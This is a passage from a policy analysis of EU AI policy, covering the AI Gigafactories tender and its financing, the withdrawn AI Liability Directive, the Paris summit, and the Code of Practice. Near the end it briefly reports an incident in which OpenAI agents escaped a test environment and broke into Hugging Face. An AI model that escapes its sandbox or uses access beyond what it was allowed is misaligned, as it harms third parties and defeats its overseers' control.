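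For this call, EuroHPC JU and the member states will buy computing time from the finished sites instead of using the layered fund. The operators must raise the money and build first, knowing that part of their capacity already has a buyer. The regulation also allowed the EU to help pay for construction directly, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains, but the tender does not use that option. The EU's purchases can reach 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure. This arrangement is safer for taxpayers than taking the first losses, since they pay for computing time they can use, but it leaves investors with more of the risk.

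Only the first phase has firm EU funding, about €1 billion. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. Member states had not yet agreed on that budget when Open Future published *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) in July. The firm EU money is therefore about 3% of the €30 billion and 0.5% of the €200 billion announced in Paris. National pledges also depend on the outcome of the call, because a country's commitment lapses if no site there wins, according to EuroHPC JU's FAQs from before the call opened.

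Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that none had arrived and that the Commission had extended the deadline to 3 December. Companies often submit large bids just before the deadline, so having none three weeks early is weak evidence of a lack of interest. The second extension is more informative. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU moved the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit money, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). It kept the December date for the larger sites.

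On 16 November, Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda announced that they want to run a single gigafactory spread across Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia, Valmiera in Latvia and a Swedish site they have yet to choose, as Stan reported in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026). In their announcement, the companies described InvestAI as a plan to raise €30 billion.

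By early December 2026, EuroHPC JU had not chosen any sites. It expected to select the larger ones in early 2027 and wanted operations to begin within 18 months. That fits the mid-2028 target in Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026), though the Lot 1 sites will probably open later.

### Cost, demand and American chips

The Commission's case for the gigafactories is partly about capacity and partly about independence. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that the seven sites together would more than double the EU's computing power for AI. The EU also relies on other countries for over 80% of its key digital products, services and infrastructure, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. When the call opened, Virkkunen described access to computing power on this scale as "a strategic necessity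 for Europe" (ITPro, *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*). The case also fits Draghi's view that Europe's problem with AI is largely one of investment.

Some of the companies that might build the sites doubt that they would be financially viable. Deutsche Telekom is considering a gigafactory in Bavaria, but its chief executive, Tim Höttges, said in November 2026 that he was "somewhat disappointed" by the tender. He had expected public buyers to guarantee 30% to 35% of a site's use, but the guarantee covers only the computing equipment, and he put its real value at 10% to 15%. He also objected that operators would have to reserve 60% of their capacity for the public sector, which would be expensive whenever it stood idle. His investors could not finance the project on these terms, according to Bernhard in *Ausverkauft*. As a possible bidder, Höttges has an interest in a better offer,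 but the 30% to 35% he expected is close to the 34% that the rules imply, with 17% from the EU and 17% from member states.

Demand is harder to judge. At the same press conference, Telekom announced that its own AI site in Munich, which opened in February 2026, had sold out and that it would double the number of chips there. Its customers include Siemens and Daimler Truck. German industry evidently wants to rent AI computing power from a European company. But the expanded site will draw 20 megawatts, while Höttges spoke of more than 100 for a gigafactory, so sales in Munich don't show whether seven much larger sites would also fill up.

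Open Future, a think tank, points out that EuroHPC JU has planned for a shortage of European customers. Under the tender, large global cloud companies can act as main customers, especially in the early years, and the services they run on a site may be exempt from its sovereignty conditions. Bidders must present a plan, with deadlines, for attracting a wider range of European users. Open Future worries that the companies best able to fill a gigafactory are the American ones whose hold on the European market the plan is supposed to loosen. It also questions whether European AI will need sites this large. That objection is reasonable, but a government that waits for proof of demand before building will have nothing to offer for several years after the demand appears.

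The conditions on control are otherwise strict. A legal entity under EU control must lead each consortium, and data from a site's core activities must stay in the EU and under the law of a member state. This gives a hospital or a carmaker some protection if a foreign court demands its data.

The conditions restrict hardware much less. Consortia may buy chips from Europe or from "likeminded" countries, and most will come from the US. After the EU's trade deal with Washington, the Commission signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure supplies. These letters offer weak protection if an American government restricts exports. The sites would keep running on their existing chips but fall behind within a few years, because a gigafactory has to replace its chips regularly to stay useful for training the largest models.

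## The withdrawn liability directive and the debate over a turn from safety

The AI Liability Directive was a 2022 proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to claim compensation in court. The Commission dropped it in the week of the summit. Giving up a planned protection goes further than promising to simplify existing rules, so the argument that Europe turned away from safety depends heavily on this decision.

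### What the directive would have done

Under the AI Act, authorities can fine a company that breaks the rules, but the fine does not compensate the people harmed. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat who helped negotiate the Act, makes this point in Soares's *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (2026). The directive would have helped victims sue for damages.

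A woman who loses a job opportunity because a CV-ranking tool put her near the bottom of the list might suspect that the tool marks down career breaks, which would disadvantage mothers. To win damages from the software company, she would usually have to prove that it was at fault and that its fault caused her a loss, but most of the evidence would be in the company's files.

Nannini (2025) explains the two main remedies in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*. Under Article 3, once the claimant had shown that her claim was plausible, a court could have ordered the company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached the relevant duty. Under Article 4, if she showed that the company had broken a relevant AI Act duty, for example by training the tool on poor data, the court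 could have presumed that this fault caused her low ranking.

The company could have rebutted both presumptions, perhaps by showing that she lacked a required qualification and would have ranked low anyway. She would still have had to prove that the ranking harmed her.

Another EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive, makes producers of defective software liable even without fault, but mainly for physical injury, damaged property and lost data. It does not cover discrimination, so it would not help her. The AI Liability Directive would have helped her, though probably not soon, because its Article 4 presumption relied on the AI Act's high-risk duties, which for hiring tools now do not start until December 2027.

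### Vance's speech and the work programme

On Tuesday 11 February, US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He wanted international rules that promote AI, and urged Europeans to be more optimistic about it. He also warned that "America cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on US technology companies (Birchard, 2025, *How EU wants to change AI, big tech image amid US pressure*, from the German broadcaster DW). He criticised the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and met von der Leyen on the sidelines.

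The Commission adopted its 2025 work programme the same day and presented it to Parliament on Wednesday, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. An annex listed the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal, but the decision was not yet final. Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said on Wednesday that legislators only had to tell the Commission if they still wanted to work on the proposal, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *We'll keep AI Liability Directive alive if legislators ask, EU Commission says*. The Council was unlikely to ask, and the Commission went ahead with the withdrawal.

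Its representatives have since explained the decision in several ways:

| Date | Source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2025 | Work programme | "No foreseeable agreement" |
| Mid-February 2025 | Virkkunen to the Financial Times | Less bureaucracy, to make Europe more competitive; no US pressure |
| 9 April 2025 | Virkkunen to Parliament's legal affairs committee | A directive would not have created uniform rules |
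| 22 October 2026 | Commissioner Jozef Síkela to Parliament | "Big reluctance" in the Council |

The argument about bureaucracy fits the directive poorly. *Europe dials back AI rules and officials deny U.S. influence* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Virkkunen wanted to spare companies additional reporting obligations, but the directive concerned what happens in court after someone has suffered harm. Companies might have kept more records in case of a lawsuit, which is a real burden but different from a reporting obligation.

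Her legal argument in April was stronger. She told the committee that member states implement a directive in different ways, whereas a regulation binds them all equally (Kroet, *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*). The proposal also expressly let countries keep rules that were more generous to claimants. This is a good reason to replace the directive with a regulation, but the Commission has not proposed one. Virkkunen added that the EU should fully implement the AI Act before proposing new rules, which suggests that she did not want a replacement soon in any form.

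### Deadlock, lobbying or US pressure

The directive was in fact deadlocked before Donald Trump returned to the White House. According to Nannini, national governments objected most to the disclosure rule. Italy, Belgium, Austria and Lithuania said their courts had no comparable procedure. France led the opposition and by October 2024 was arguing that the directive might "do more harm than good". Czechia pointed out that nobody had produced court cases to show the need for it. The Netherlands and Sweden were more sympathetic but still found it too complex.

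Parliament was divided too. In January 2025 Kosma Złotowski, the Polish conservative handling the directive in the internal market committee, called it "premature and unnecessary". Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that in February the centre-right EPP, the liberals and the right-wing Patriots rejected the directive in that committee's opinion. Nannini reports that the same committee later voted to continue working on the rules.

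Deadlock alone does not explain the timing. The Commission had sent legislators an updated text as recently as July 2024. On 21 January 2025 Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the directive, published a timetable running into 2026. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the proposal, was still publicly defending it on the day his colleagues decided to withdraw it. The most important change since July was the arrival of a new Commission that wanted to be seen cutting rules, and the directive was easy to cut because it had stalled.

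Voss blames lobbying for the withdrawal. He told the IAPP that technology companies saw any liability rules as "an existential threat to their business models" and that the Commission had caved in. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group for technology companies, welcomed the withdrawal and asked the Commission to review other digital proposals. That shows what the industry wanted, but not that lobbying caused the withdrawal. Voss had also lost a law he had worked on for years. He accused the Commission on LinkedIn of a "Wild West approach" to liability, in the same week that Virkkunen told the Financial Times that the digital world "can't be a wild west". His post disappeared within a day, and Nannini assumes that his party's leadership put pressure on him.

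The evidence for US pressure is mostly circumstantial. Vance's speech is very unlikely to have caused the withdrawal, because the Commission adopted the programme on the day he spoke and its staff must have prepared it earlier. Trump's earlier tariff threats could have influenced officials. Virkkunen's denial doesn't settle the matter, since admitting to pressure would have damaged the EU's credibility. But France objected to the directive before the US election, and the Commission had its own reasons to drop it. American pressure may have made the decision easier, but the Commission could well have made it anyway.

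### Whether the withdrawal simplified anything

Nannini argues that the withdrawal made liability more complicated for companies. For harms that the Product Liability Directive does not cover, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy, they face 27 national systems with different rules on evidence and proof. A start-up expanding from Portugal to Poland needs legal advice in both countries, while a large American company already has the lawyers. In his report, Draghi had made a similar complaint about fragmented rules.

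Nannini is probably right about the direction of the effect but overstates its size. The directive would have set only a common minimum, so companies would still have had to check where national law went further. Peter Craddock, a lawyer at Keller and Heckman, told the IAPP that the national differences do not usually change outcomes much. Nannini's cost figures also come from other fields. He cites a finding that the GDPR cut EU companies' profits by 8.1% on average, but the GDPR is an EU-wide regulation, so the finding may reflect the cost of a demanding common law rather than the cost of not having one.

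He is more persuasive on whether liability discourages innovation. He cites research by Viscusi and Moore, who found that companies developed more new products when they expected low or moderate liability costs, and fewer when they expected very high ones. The directive's costs would probably have been towards the lower end, since it mostly made existing duties easier to enforce.

The differences could matter more to victims than Craddock suggests. The rejected job applicant might get the company's records in one country but not in another. EU law requires national judges to make its rights effective in practice, so they could narrow this gap, but only case by case.

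### How observers read the summit

The EU and sixty countries, including China, India, France and Germany, signed the summit's declaration, which calls for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" and for narrower digital divides. The US and Britain refused to sign, for quite different reasons. Vance objected to too much regulation, while the British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

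AI safety researchers criticised the summit for almost the opposite reason to Vance's. Yoshua Bengio, who had chaired an international scientific report on AI risks for the summit, said leaders had missed a chance to take those risks seriously. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also called the summit a missed opportunity. They were criticising the whole summit, whose agenda France had set, more than the Commission.

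Bortoletto thought the EU had moved towards the US, and saw "some harmony" between the two on AI. Both wanted fewer obstacles for companies. But the EU signed a declaration that the US rejected, and it kept the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the two laws that most annoyed the US government.

Birchard made the more modest and more easily supported claim that the EU was changing its image, trying to look friendlier to industry. She noted that von der Leyen said "rules" and "regulations" only once in her speech, and talked mainly about innovation and investment. Carla Hustedt, of the Mercator Foundation, told Birchard she feared that an "anti-regulation narrative" would lead to "us not taking implementation seriously". Brian Chen had a similar worry at the summit, though he feared weaker protections in the AI Act itself. Hustedt welcomed the investment but argued that European companies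 also need transparency rules, because they have to know whether the AI they buy is safe and unbiased.

Mügge and Saari (2025), in *The EU AI Policy Pivot*, asked whether Europe was adapting or capitulating, and left the answer open. They wrote that looser rules might look like a concession to American companies but could also be meant to win European firms' support for a new industrial policy. They saw little coordination behind the directive's withdrawal and called it "a sign of dissensus, not consensus", a view the Council's record supports.

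### Safety in von der Leyen's speech and the Code of Practice

Von der Leyen's speech does not clearly show a turn from safety. She described Paris as the third summit on AI safety, despite its new title, and said that AI "has to be safe" and that "safety is in the interest of business" (von der Leyen, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, 2025). She defended the AI Act as a single set of safety rules for 450 million people in place of 27 national ones, then immediately promised to cut red tape.

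Virkkunen also treated safety largely as the work of earlier summits. She said they had laid the groundwork and this one was about action, by which she meant faster innovation and more investment. Her praise for a single set of rules is in tension with the Commission's work programme, in which the Commission moved that same day to abandon a common minimum for liability and leave the matter to national law.

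The Code of Practice is better evidence, because its drafters had to decide which risks companies must test for. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society. In the first two drafts, companies had to consider large-scale discrimination and threats to elections. In the third, published in March 2025, the drafters moved such risks to a list that companies could choose to consider.

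On 25 March, Benifei and other current and former lawmakers who had negotiated the Act sent Virkkunen a protest letter, which Fortune published in full. They called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow an agreed law through a code. Benifei suspected American pressure and warned that concessions would never satisfy the Trump administration. But after meeting the AI Office's experts, he thought the drafters might reverse the changes.

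The final Code, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security. Providers of the most powerful models must identify, assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life, starting before it reaches the market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They must always examine four dangers: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model.

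"Safety" in this debate can therefore mean protection from catastrophic risks or from everyday harms such as discrimination. The Commission kept the duties on catastrophic risks largely intact after Paris. It was more willing to compromise on everyday harms, which were central to the liability directive and to the high-risk rules that the Digital Omnibus on AI later delayed.

### Virkkunen on safety in 2026

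At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, Virkkunen defended the AI Act much as she had at her hearing, repeating that the most sensitive systems must "be tested before entering the market". With AI developing so fast, she said, the "safety and security of society cannot be ignored" (NDTV, *Safety, Security Of Society Can't Be Ignored*, 2026). At the time, the Commission was asking lawmakers to postpone the rules that would require such tests. In another interview at the summit, she argued that AI governance should move beyond safety debates to access and practical results, according to a paraphrase in Telecom Live's *Rules are necessary for AI, but they must support innovation*.

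Virkkunen put more weight on safety after the summer. In July, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Virkkunen said the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026). In mid-September, a Commission spokesperson said companies have to prove their services are safe if they want to operate in the EU.

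Her sharpest criticism came at a summit in Dublin on 14 October, where she said competition was so fierce that companies did not seem to spend enough time and resources testing their models, and that they did not always know what their own agents were doing (Noovo Info, *L'UE s'inquiète d'une course à l'IA au détriment de la sécurité*, 2026). She had also promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. This suggests that the Commission does not simply follow Washington.

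Still, she maintained that the AI Act was adequate for rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). That is doubtful, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. The AI Office is also short of specialists. It has grown to 140 staff, slightly more than Virkkunen predicted at her hearing, but only 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Voss says enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. Hustedt's fear has not fully come true, since the AI Office is using its powers. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how they had changed their safety practices after the incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

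The incidents also revived the argument about liability. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Maltese social democrat Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" in a parliamentary debate on 22 October. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. She wants a new liability act that also covers testing and development. Reviving the old text might not achieve that, because its disclosure rule applied only to high-risk systems. Síkela replied for the Commission that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability. Arba Kokalari, who had helped lead Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus on AI, said that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.
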